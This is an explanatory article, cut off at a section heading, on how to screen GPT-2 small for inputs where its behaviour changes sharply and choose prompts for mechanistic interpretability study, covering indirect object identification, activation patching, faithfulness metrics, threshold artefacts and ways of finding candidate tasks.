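# Finding inputs on which a small language model's behaviour changes sharply, and choosing cases for mechanistic study

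## What a behavioural screen is and what internal analysis needs from it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it. With language models, they usually take one narrow behaviour at a time, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the parts of the model that produce it. They first have to find the behaviour and choose the prompts on which to study it.

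A behavioural screen is a systematic search for inputs on which a model's behaviour changes. The researcher runs many prompts through the model, looks only at the outputs, and notes where they change. The prompts are normally grouped into categories by a stated property, such as name, number format or sentence structure, and the interesting result is a category on which the model behaves differently than it does on neighbouring categories. Internal analysis comes afterwards and requires more of the prompts than a screen run for its own sake would.

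### Tokens, logits and the running example

A GPT-type language model takes a text and gives a raw score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. Tokens are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, including the space before it, while a rare word or name may split into several. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of these values over the whole vocabulary.

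The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, gives an example with GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with roughly 120 million parameters. The prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ..." is 16 tokens long. The model gives the token "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%. The next most likely tokens are "the" and "John", with logits of 15.38 and 15.35 and probabilities under 5% each.

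The gap between "Mary" and "John", 2.74, is the logit difference, or margin. Raising *e* to that power gives the ratio of the two probabilities, about 15 to 1. Unlike the plain probability of "Mary", the margin isolates the choice between the two names. The plain probability also depends on whether the sentence should continue with a name at all, since "The", "them" and "his" are all among the model's top five candidates.

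That choice is called indirect object identification, or IOI. A sentence introduces two people, repeats one of them as the giver, and stops just before naming the receiver: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated 100,000 such prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of them, with a mean margin of 3.56. It got the other 700 or so wrong, and its trouble with a few particular names makes IOI a good running example.

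Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report a lower figure of 92% for the same model and task in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They used their own prompts and let the model generate its answer freely, so it counts as a miss when the model ranks "the" first.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and passes these vectors through 12 layers. The running vector at a given token position is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, so that after layer *l* the vector is

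h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here *a* is the output of the layer's attention heads and *f* is the output of its MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). An attention head moves information between positions. It weights the current and earlier tokens and copies a transformed mixture of their contents to the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. An MLP layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits.

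Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate approximately how much each component contributes to the final margin (a rescaling step before the logits keeps the sum from being exact). On IOI prompts, a handful of heads account for most of the margin. Two heads in layer 9 increase it strongly, and one head in each of layers 10 and 11 reduces it. The layout also limits the possible explanations, because a computation at the second "John" can affect the answer only if attention heads carry its result to the final "to".

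### Choosing, locating and testing

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that studies of this kind had come to follow. The researcher first observes a behaviour, writes a set of prompts that reproduces it (the "dataset", though it isn't used for training), and picks a metric for how strongly the model shows it. They then choose how finely to divide the model, into whole heads and MLP layers or into single neurons, and whether to treat each token position separately. Next, they run a long series of interventions to find and remove the parts that don't affect the metric. Researchers usually repeat this process several times with a slightly different dataset or level of detail.

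*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds two later stages, one to work out what each surviving component does and one to evaluate the result.

Conmy and colleagues automated only the removal of connections that a behaviour doesn't depend on. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the continuation should be above 17, their program kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Researchers still had to choose the behaviour, dataset and metric, and a behavioural screen can help with those choices.

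### One activation-patching run

The standard intervention is activation patching. An activation is the value a component computes on a given input. Patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, to see whether the output changes. It requires a contrast pair, which is two prompts that differ in one controlled respect and have different correct answers.

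TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* works through a complete case on GPT-2 small. The "corrupted" prompt is the milk sentence above, which should end in "Mary". The "clean" prompt replaces "John gave" with "Mary gave" and should end in "John".

1. Score both prompts with one metric, the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". The clean prompt gives 4.276 and the corrupted one −2.738, which is the earlier margin of 2.74 with its sign reversed.
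2. Store every activation from the clean run.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one position overwrite the residual stream with the stored clean vector. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Convert the new margin into a score, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it restored the clean answer in full. A patched margin of 0.769 lies halfway and would score 0.5.
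5. Repeat for every layer and position. With 12 layers and 17 positions (the 16 tokens and a marker at the start of the text) that makes 204 patched runs.

In the early layers, only the position of the second subject matters, because no other token differs between the prompts. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final "to", and after those layers, patching that position restores the answer.

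Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows what is necessary to keep it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the difference with two toy circuits. In the first, a component responds only when two earlier components are both right, so restoring just one of them does nothing, but breaking either has an effect. In the second, one correct component is enough, so restoring either has an effect, but breaking just one does nothing. The IOI circuit contains this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that supply the name only after an experimenter disables the heads that normally do so.

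### Circuits and faithfulness

Patching one activation at a time produces a list of components that may contribute to a behaviour. Researchers want to make a larger claim, that a particular circuit is responsible for it. If the model is a graph *G*, with components as nodes and the routes between them as edges, a circuit *C* is the subgraph they consider responsible. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads. Some of them, active at the second "John", signal that this name has occurred before. Others carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer a last group, the name mover heads, away from "John", so they copy "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues did not try to explain the MLP layers.

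To test such a claim, researchers keep the circuit, disable everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Disabling usually means giving a component the value it takes on the contrast prompt, or an average over many prompts. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here *m* is the metric, usually the logit difference. *m(G)* is its value for the full model, and *m(∅)* is its value with every component disabled. In the milk example, *m(G)* is 4.276. If every component takes its value from the contrast prompt, the output is that prompt's output, so *m(∅)* is −2.738. A circuit that kept a margin of 3.0 would score 5.738 / 7.014, or 0.82.

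The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) took a circuit found on addition problems in the much larger Llama-3.1-8B and measured it on a different task, recalling which object was in which box. It scored −0.17, which is worse than having no circuit. A score above 1 means that the circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen when it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely.

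Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two metrics because the word had been used both for finding the parts of a model that help performance and for matching the full model, including its harmful parts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in how one disables the rest of the model often shift the score significantly. A score such as "82% faithful" therefore means little unless the prompts and the method of disabling are also reported.

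### What the choice of prompts settles in advance

Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In the milk pair, both sentences contain two names, a shop and a gift, so any component that registers that a name should come next has the same activation in both runs, and patching misses it. Heimersheim and Nanda list alternative prompts for an IOI sentence that begins with "John and Mary" and continues with "John gave", each of which reveals different components.

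| Contrast prompt | What differs from the original | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary gave | the giver and receiver exchange roles | the receiver's name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | the names exchange places throughout | the receiver's name only, since its position stays the same |
| John and Mary … Alice gave | no name occurs twice | what is specific to IOI, such as the repetition |
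| Alice and Bob … Charlie gave | every name | all the components involved |

None of these is the correct contrast. Their advice is to explore with narrow differences, which help identify what each component tracks, and to confirm a finished hypothesis on a wide range of prompts. In either case, the result holds only for the prompts used.

The dataset also constrains the answer because, as Rai and colleagues observe, the usual workflow averages importance scores over all the prompts and returns one circuit, without checking whether the model processes every prompt in the same way. If the dataset mixes names that GPT-2 small handles with names it fails on, the procedure will still return a single circuit for all of them.

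The two prompts in a pair must also have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The IOI studies use only single-token names, which excludes any name that splits into more than one token, regardless of how the model treats it.

The model should also do the task well, since poor performance suggests that there may be no settled mechanism to find. Of the tasks in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 small does well only on IOI, and it scores 10% or less on the others. This requirement also biases researchers towards easy tasks. It is awkward for a study of failures, where small margins can inflate the patching score. If a difficult name leaves margins of 0.2 on one prompt and −0.1 on its partner, the denominator of the score is 0.3, so a shift of 0.15 counts as restoring half the behaviour. The same shift would score 0.02 in the milk pair. Failures are therefore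 most useful beside closely matched successes, where the gap is wide enough to measure against.

The resulting prompts, with their contrasts and controls, form the probe set. A probe set is easy to confuse with a probing classifier, an older tool. A probing classifier is a small model that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether the text is French. High accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the property, but not whether the model uses it. A probe set is a list of inputs and involves no training. The causal evidence comes from the interventions that researchers perform on those inputs.

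### Why small models

The most obvious reason to use a small model is that it needs less compute. One contrast pair took 204 patched runs at a coarse grain, and testing connections one by one takes orders of magnitude more. This is feasible on a model the size of GPT-2 small, as is a screen of 100,000 prompts, so a researcher can run a whole list of names through every template instead of sampling. Storing all the activations of a run is also easy, whereas in larger models the memory required can become prohibitive. The tools are mature too. The TransformerLens tutorials use GPT-2 small as their standard example, and newcomers can check their results against the published IOI circuit.

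Some evidence suggests that findings from small models carry over to larger ones. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks in the Pythia models, an open family with saved checkpoints, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and across 300 billion tokens of training. Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name mover head acquired its role after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion, though the model could still do the task. The overall algorithm for IOI stayed stable once it had formed, and the larger models used much the same one.

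This is encouraging for work on GPT-2 small, but it covers only one model family and tasks that even small models can learn. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks might behave differently. Even within IOI, the details vary between models. One type of head lowers the score of the right name in GPT-2 small, but in the Pythia models it mostly lowers the score of the wrong name, which helps them do the task.

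## Measuring a change in behaviour and deciding what counts as sharp

A behavioural screen scores every prompt, and which inputs look unusual depends partly on the measure used. The same outputs can show an abrupt failure under one measure and a gradual decline under another. A researcher therefore has to choose a measure and define what counts as a sharp change before reading the results.

### Five measures

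In the table, z(t) is the logit the model gives to token t, and p(t) is its probability. y is the right token and w is the chosen wrong token. A prime marks the same quantity for a second version of the prompt, and exp(z) means *e* to the power z.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of prompts on which z(y) is higher than the logit of every other candidate |
| Probability of the right token | p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(t)) |
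| Logit difference, or margin | m = z(y) − z(w) = ln p(y) − ln p(w) |
| Flip rate | share of prompt pairs on which the top answer differs between the two versions |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ Σ p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)] + ½ Σ p′(t) ln[p′(t)/q(t)], where q = (p + p′)/2 |

Accuracy is the easiest measure to report and the coarsest. A prompt with a margin of 0.01 counts the same as one with a margin of 5, and changes in opposite directions cancel. If a model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly, and a rewrite makes 10 of those answers wrong and corrects 10 of the wrong ones, accuracy stays at 80% but the flip rate is 20%. Studies can also define "flips" differently. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts only changes from right to wrong among the prompts the model first answered correctly, which here would give 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

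Probability is continuous, but the same change in the margin can move it by very different amounts. If "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, adding 2 to the margin raises the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 88% when the margin was 0, and from 98.2% to 99.8% when it was 4. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the margin for this reason. A component that lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the margin whatever the margin was before, but its effect on the probability depends on everything else the model computes.

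Log probability is a compromise. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measure sensitivity to rewording as ln p′(y) − ln p(y), the change in the right token's log probability between two prompts with the same meaning. They apply it to 12 phrasings of each question, with GPT-2 small among their models. This measure needs no wrong token for comparison, which helps when a task has no obvious one. But it changes little once the right token is much more likely than any other, and like the plain probability, it doesn't isolate the choice between the two names.

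The margin can grow because the right token's logit rose or because the wrong token's logit fell. In a screen over names, a rare name in the role of the giver may have a low logit in any sentence, and the margin will then be large even if the model is no better at identifying who received the milk. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

The researcher also has to choose which wrong token to compare with the right one. In IOI, the repeated name is the natural choice. For three-letter acronyms, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) uses the wrong capital with the highest logit and calculates the margin for each letter separately. The average margin is 2.22, which would give the right letter a probability of 90.2% if those two letters were the only options. In the milk prompt, the wrong token with the highest logit is "the", not "John", but their logits are so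 close that the margin hardly changes (2.71 with "the", 2.74 with "John"). On prompts where the logits are further apart, the choice can determine whether the model passes or fails.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two output distributions across all tokens. It is 0 when they are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. It doesn't require a defined right answer, so it is useful for finding changes that the researcher didn't think of. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. A shift of probability from "the" to "a" counts as much as an equal shift from "Mary" to "John", given the same starting values. When the divergence is large, the researcher needs to read the outputs before judging the change.

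### Three kinds of sharp change

**Between categories.** The researcher compares groups of prompts, such as those containing one name with those containing other names. Names have no natural order, so "sharp" can only mean that the gap between groups is large compared with the ordinary variation from name to name. Averages can mislead, because a mean margin of 2 can come from prompts that all have margins near 2, or from a mixture with half at 4 and half at 0. A histogram distinguishes these cases, and the mixture would be the more interesting find.

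**Between two nearly identical inputs.** What counts as a failure depends on the edit. A meaning-preserving rewrite should leave the answer unchanged, so a flip is a failure. In a contrast pair, the edit changes the right answer, and the model fails if it doesn't flip. Whether the margin changes sign also depends on which token's logit is subtracted from which. In the milk pair, the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary" changes sign with the giver, as it should. If the researcher instead subtracts the wrong name's logit from the right name's in each prompt, both margins are positive.

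When the inputs differ along an ordered variable, such as a number or a length, a change in behaviour is sharp if most of it happens over a small part of the variable's range.

An input can count as sharp in one sense but not in another. For example, a name with a low margin in every sentence stands out from other names, even if no single edit to the rest of the sentence changes the answer.

### Locating a transition along an ordered variable

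Physicists face a similar problem when they look for the temperature at which a material changes state without knowing which property to watch. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) adapts one of the physicists' methods to text. The adapted method has four steps.

1. Choose evenly spaced values of the variable T, put each into the prompt, and obtain the model's output distribution.
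2. At each midpoint between two neighbouring values, average the distributions for the L values to the left, and do the same for the L values to the right.
3. Compute a divergence between the two averages.
4. Plot the divergence against the midpoints. A local peak marks a candidate transition.

An invented example shows why comparing the average outputs on either side of a midpoint separates a jump from a slope. The prompt is "T is larger than 42. True or False?", and the model puts all its probability on the two words. Suppose the probability of "True" is 0.1 for T up to 42 and 0.9 from 43 on. The divergence is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p(t) − p′(t)|, which with two possible answers equals the difference in the probability of "True". With L = 3, so that each average covers three values of T, the distance is 0.80 at the midpoint 42.5, 0.53 one step away, 0.27 two steps away, and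 0 beyond that. Suppose instead that the probability climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in 20 equal steps. The total change is the same, but along most of the slope the two averages are three steps apart, so the distance stays at 0.12 and has no peak.

Arnold and colleagues ran this prompt on real models, drawing 10,280 short outputs for each value of T. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and a chat-tuned Llama 3 8B both had a clear peak around 42. The curves were flat for the base versions of the same models and for Pythia models up to 6.9 billion parameters. A screen based only on the next token doesn't need sampling, because a single run of the model gives the whole distribution.

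A peak shows where the output changes, but not why. When the prompt was a bare number, every Pythia model tested had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is the tokenizer, which encodes numbers in the range below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 as two. Mistral and Llama 3, which split numbers by a fixed rule, had no peak there. Anyone who screens a small model on dates or quantities should check the token boundaries before searching for a circuit that handles large numbers.

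The window length L also affects what the method finds. Comparing Pythia checkpoints from different stages of training, Arnold and colleagues found peaks at L = 1 where the output changed at a single checkpoint and then returned almost to its earlier state. They checked this by directly comparing the points on either side, and treated these peaks as outliers rather than transitions. A larger L averages them out. But someone looking for isolated failures may want to study a single number whose output differs from its neighbours', so it is worth running both L = 1 and a larger L. The grid spacing should stay fixed because, for small steps at L = 1, the divergence grows with the square of the step, so doubling the spacing roughly quadruples the score even though the model's behaviour is no more abrupt.

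When the right answers depend on the ordered variable, a measure can compare the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) adds up the probability GPT-2 small gives to all later two-digit years and subtracts the probability it gives to the rest. This probability difference averages 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered "99" would also score very well, so the paper also reports cutoff sharpness, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) explains that this second score guards against valid but constant output. GPT-2 small's average cutoff sharpness is 6.0%, which is low partly because dozens of years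 may share the probability, and it varies a great deal between prompts, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

### How a threshold creates apparent sharpness

Accuracy and flip rate both depend only on the sign of the margin, not its size. Suppose a rewrite shifts the margin by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input with a positive starting margin *m* flips when the shift is below −*m*. This happens with probability Φ(−*m*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of that normal distribution.

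| Starting margin | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3.56 (the IOI average) | 0.02% |

By construction, the rewrite moves the margins of all four inputs by the same typical amount. The input at 0.2 flips about 18 times as often as the input at 2 because its starting margin is lower. A researcher who ranked names by flip rate would conclude that some are far more sensitive to rewording, and might look inside the model for a mechanism that causes this, instead of asking why their starting margins are low. Flip rate can also miss large changes. An input whose margin drops from 6 to 2 has moved further than any of these four typically do, but it doesn't count as a flip.

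Hu and colleagues found that in the much larger Qwen3-32B, ranking rewrites by the starting margin alone places one that breaks the answer above a harmless one about 87% of the time.

The same thing happens along an ordered variable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states the general form. If a continuous score Z changes smoothly and a benchmark records only whether Z exceeds a threshold τ, the recorded result can still jump. In an invented example, each extra clause lowers the average margin by 0.5, starting from 2, and prompts of the same length scatter around the average with standard deviation 0.5. Accuracy is 98% after two extra clauses and 2% after six, although the margin falls steadily and nothing in the model has to change at the fourth clause. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, accuracy drops from almost 100% after three clauses to almost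 0% after five. Prompts from a single template may well have little scatter, so screens that use them are prone to sharp drops of this kind.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about the same artefact with model size as the ordered variable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it.

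Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mostly from the metric. Over 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, were scored all-or-nothing, either by whether the right option ranked first or by whether the output matched the target exactly. If each of L answer tokens is right with probability *p*, and the tokens are roughly independent, an exact match has probability *p*^L. A smooth rise in *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 then raises the chance of an exact match on a five-token answer from 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement became gradual. For Google's LaMDA models, they replaced the ranking score with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between 1 and the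 probability the model gave to what happened. The jumps disappeared there too.

An example quoted in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) shows how requiring every digit to be correct can make a gradual improvement look sharp. On three-digit addition, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If the answer is treated as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of each score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. The second increase in model size is also far bigger than the first, and per doubling of size, per-digit accuracy rises a little more slowly over the second increase.

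Berti and colleagues nonetheless criticise Schaeffer and colleagues, arguing that counting wrong tokens is a doubtful measure of arithmetic, since answering 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also cite later work that found jumps even with continuous scores. Du and colleagues (2024) found them with the Brier score, and Gu and colleagues (2025) found abrupt transitions in validation loss as they varied model size and the mix of training data. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

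In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers, changing only the random seed between runs of the same size. They then tested the models on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle the longer sums and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a jump if the next model happened to fall in the other cluster. The clusters also appeared under a continuous score, the highest token loss in each answer averaged over all answers.

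A screen of GPT-2 small holds the model fixed, so it can't determine whether abilities emerge with scale. It can still test whether the scoring threshold created a gap in behaviour, by keeping the same outputs, replacing the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one that still reflects the task, and checking whether the gap remains. The threshold didn't create the gap if the margins for a set of names form two separate clusters, but it may have if they form one broad peak that straddles zero.

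### Faults that small models add

**Floor effects.** A model that gets 1% of prompts right will score zero on a set of 100 more than a third of the time. Two categories can both score zero even though the model is close to the answer in one and far from it in the other. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-3 models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, scored above chance once they were tested on enough items. Using more prompts helps, but measuring the margin helps more, because it distinguishes −0.5 from −5 even when both count as failures.

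A score well below chance is often a sign that the model isn't answering in the form the test requires. Zhao and colleagues partly reset the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark. With 10% exam questions in the mix, one cluster of runs scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the other stayed near 0% because its runs hadn't learned to produce an option letter.

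Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this kind of problem directly. They compared having a model write out its answer with measuring the probabilities it gives to a set of answers. They also compared asking it in words which word comes next with reading off that word's probability. The first method in each pair is more demanding and gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. This may partly explain why the base models in the "larger than 42" test had flat curves. GPT-2 small, which is much smaller than most of them, handles a greater-than relation when it only has to complete a sentence. The models and tasks differ, so this is only a suspicion, but it is a reason to write prompts for a small model as ordinary text to continue.

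The margin between two candidate answers can be large even when the model would almost never produce either. Reporting their combined probability shows when this happens. In the milk prompt, "Mary" and "John" together have a probability of about 75%, so the model would usually produce one of the two tokens that the margin compares.

**Answers split over several tokens.** Hu and Frank add up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens in some tasks, and average them where the answers differ in length, as "$10.00" and "$1.50" do. Adding penalises long answers, while averaging favours answers whose later tokens are almost certain given the earlier ones. For example, a two-token name with probabilities 0.10 and 0.99 has a geometric mean of 0.31, which beats a one-token name at 0.30, though the model is three times as likely to produce the one-token name. If one category has longer names than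 another, the scoring method can create the difference between them. It is safest to compare answers with the same number of tokens. Where that isn't possible, scores for each token show which tokens are responsible for the difference.

### A rule for choosing

The margin suits a task with one right token and a plausible rival, and is best recorded with both logits and the two tokens' combined probability. If several tokens count as right, the difference between the total probability of right and wrong answers is more suitable. If it isn't clear in advance what will change, or the inputs lie along an ordered variable, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the measure for finding where the change occurs. The next step is to read the outputs there and score them with one of the other two measures.

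Accuracy and flips describe what the model did, and flip rates are comparable only between inputs with similar starting margins. A change counts as sharp only if it shows in a continuous measure of the same outputs and is large compared with the changes between other neighbouring inputs or categories.

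## Where candidate tasks come from

A researcher needs a list of candidate behaviours before measuring anything. People have compiled such lists by guessing, by searching text for tokens that a model predicts unusually well or badly, and by using automated methods to group words or errors. These approaches find different kinds of behaviour, and researchers have tried some only on models many times the size of GPT-2 small.

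### Guessing against criteria

In October 2022, Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the IOI study, published an online appeal titled *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2 small*. The team wanted to study many more behaviours, so it asked readers for tasks with three properties.

1. The task occurs in the training data, ideally in a form that a regular expression (a text-search pattern) can pick out exactly.
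2. A simple rule gives the answer, preferably one that a short Python function can apply.
3. GPT-2 small follows the rule.

The acronym task meets all three criteria. After "the Big Government Agency (", the model continues with "BGA". A search for several capitalised words followed by an opening bracket finds such cases, and a short program can produce the initials. Some real acronyms break this rule, but Redwood didn't require it to hold every time. IOI fits the first criterion less well, because it is hard to write a search pattern that matches all IOI sentences and nothing else. Checking that criterion also requires a substitute for GPT-2's training data, 40 gigabytes of web pages linked from Reddit, because OpenAI never released it. Researchers search an open imitation called OpenWebText.

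The third criterion is deliberately loose. The expected answer needs a fairly high probability but doesn't have to be the most likely answer, so a suggestion that passes still has to be measured properly.

Redwood's own examples include completing a rare name such as "Tchaikovsky" after it has appeared once (known as induction), writing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" even though "cabinet" is singular, and numbering the next citation in sequence. The team was less interested in closing brackets or close variations of known tasks.

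Readers added more candidate tasks in the comments. One noticed that GPT-2 small tends to resume a quotation that breaks off mid-sentence. After the prompt *"When the truth is replaced by silence," the Soviet dissenter said,* the next token opened a new quotation about 71% of the time. Without "When", the quoted words form a complete sentence, and the figure fell to about 12%, an 18-fold drop in the odds. For other quotations, the reader reported roughly 45–70% for those that were obviously incomplete and 5–20% for those that looked complete.

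A behavioural screen is meant to find this kind of change, and the two prompts are almost a contrast pair. They aren't ready for activation patching, because deleting "When" shortens the prompt. Replacing it with "Often" would also produce a complete sentence and might keep the length the same. The reader picked the examples by hand, so the ranges are weak evidence of how common exceptions are.

Other suggestions show how easy it is to guess the wrong rule. Given a sentence that converts 204 miles to 329 km and then mentions 162 miles, the model usually adds a figure in the right format but with the wrong number, so it is following a rule about format, not arithmetic. Another reader wrote the lines "1 + 1 = 0 + 2" and "2 + 2 = 0 + 4", and the model correctly completed "3 + 3 = 0 +" with 6. It still answered 6 when "pig" replaced the zero, but with "df" it answered 5. The reader suspected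 that the model was just counting up from the 4 in the line above.

Tokenization may explain a third case. The model continued "from 154 to" with 195, and it generally gives the second number as many digits as the first. The match becomes less exact beyond five digits but improves when the number contains commas, which change how the tokenizer divides it.

Guessing takes little effort, and the results are easy to explain. But it only finds behaviours that someone thinks of, and the criteria favour clearly defined tasks on which the model succeeds, which limits what the resulting circuits can show about models in general. Redwood also pointed readers to a game in which people guess the next token of real text. The game shows players text they wouldn't have thought to write themselves, and some found it helpful for coming up with tasks.

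### Searching text by token loss

A program can search far more text than a person playing that game. A model's loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.1 means the model gave that token a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 3 means it gave about 5%. A search works as follows.

1. Run the model over ordinary text and record its loss on every token.
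2. Remove tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the same text.
3. Sort the rest by loss and read the best and worst predicted ones in context.
4. Look for a rule that covers many of them, and turn it into a template or a search pattern.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. Losses near zero were by far the most common. The average loss came mainly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the models assigned probabilities between about 3% and 0.1%.

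Many tokens with very low or very high loss are of no use. Copying is so common among the low-loss tokens that Michaud and colleagues dropped every token that completed a three-token sequence already seen in the text before doing their later analysis. Many high-loss tokens are ones nobody could predict, such as the surname of a person the text hasn't mentioned before. A high loss indicates a failure only if something in the context determines the answer, as the repeated name does in IOI.

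Running a larger model on the same text can show that a token the small model predicts badly was predictable. When Michaud and colleagues plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size, it usually fell over several sizes, but on some tokens it dropped abruptly at a single size. They caution that some of these drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size.

The search takes little compute, because a single run over a passage gives the loss on all its tokens, and it works on models smaller than GPT-2 small. Reading the results is the slow part, because a person still has to notice what a few dozen scattered tokens have in common. People also notice a pattern more readily if they already have a name for it.

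### Comparing two models word by word

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automates both the comparison between models and the search for a pattern. It works on whole words, so it can compare models with different tokenizers.

1. For each word in a collection of texts, take a vector of 768 numbers from a separate model, Longformer, that represents the word in its context. Append the probabilities that the two models under comparison gave to the word. If the word has several tokens, multiply their probabilities.
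2. Scale up the two probabilities until they make up 70% of the vector's total magnitude. Otherwise the 768 other numbers would swamp them.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors. This is a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few features out of a large set, here about 50 out of 3,000.
4. For each feature, collect up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. Keep the feature if the median gap between the two models is more than 0.1 in probability or more than 1 in log probability.
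5. Ask a strong language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) whether the words form a coherent group and what describes them. Check the description in a second pass and then by hand.

On about 80 million words of mixed text, the method found differences between models that don't show up in their average loss. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted this text much worse overall than the base version, with a perplexity (a summary of the average loss, where lower is better) of 13.9 against 9.9, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two. They include "were" in phrases like "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost equal perplexity but differed on more features than any other pair, many involving tabs and other white space.

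Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether such differences appear in text the models generate. They picked eight strings from the features that separate the two 13-billion-parameter models and counted them in 500 texts from each model. Six were significantly more frequent in the expected model's texts at the 5% level, but only three would remain significant after a strict correction for making eight tests.

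Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start gave a partly different list of features, so Tjuatja and Neubig suggest combining several runs. Some features are also near duplicates. In the comparison of the two OLMo sizes, four of the five features that favour the smaller model describe the same reference to illustrations in HTML files.

They tried the method only on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium would be a convenient pair to test because they share a tokenizer, so their predictions need no word-level alignment. The comparison would still miss any failure that both models share. It can also pick out words that neither model predicts well, because a gap of 1 in log probability may be the difference between probabilities of 3% and 1%.

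### Grouping tokens by the model's gradients

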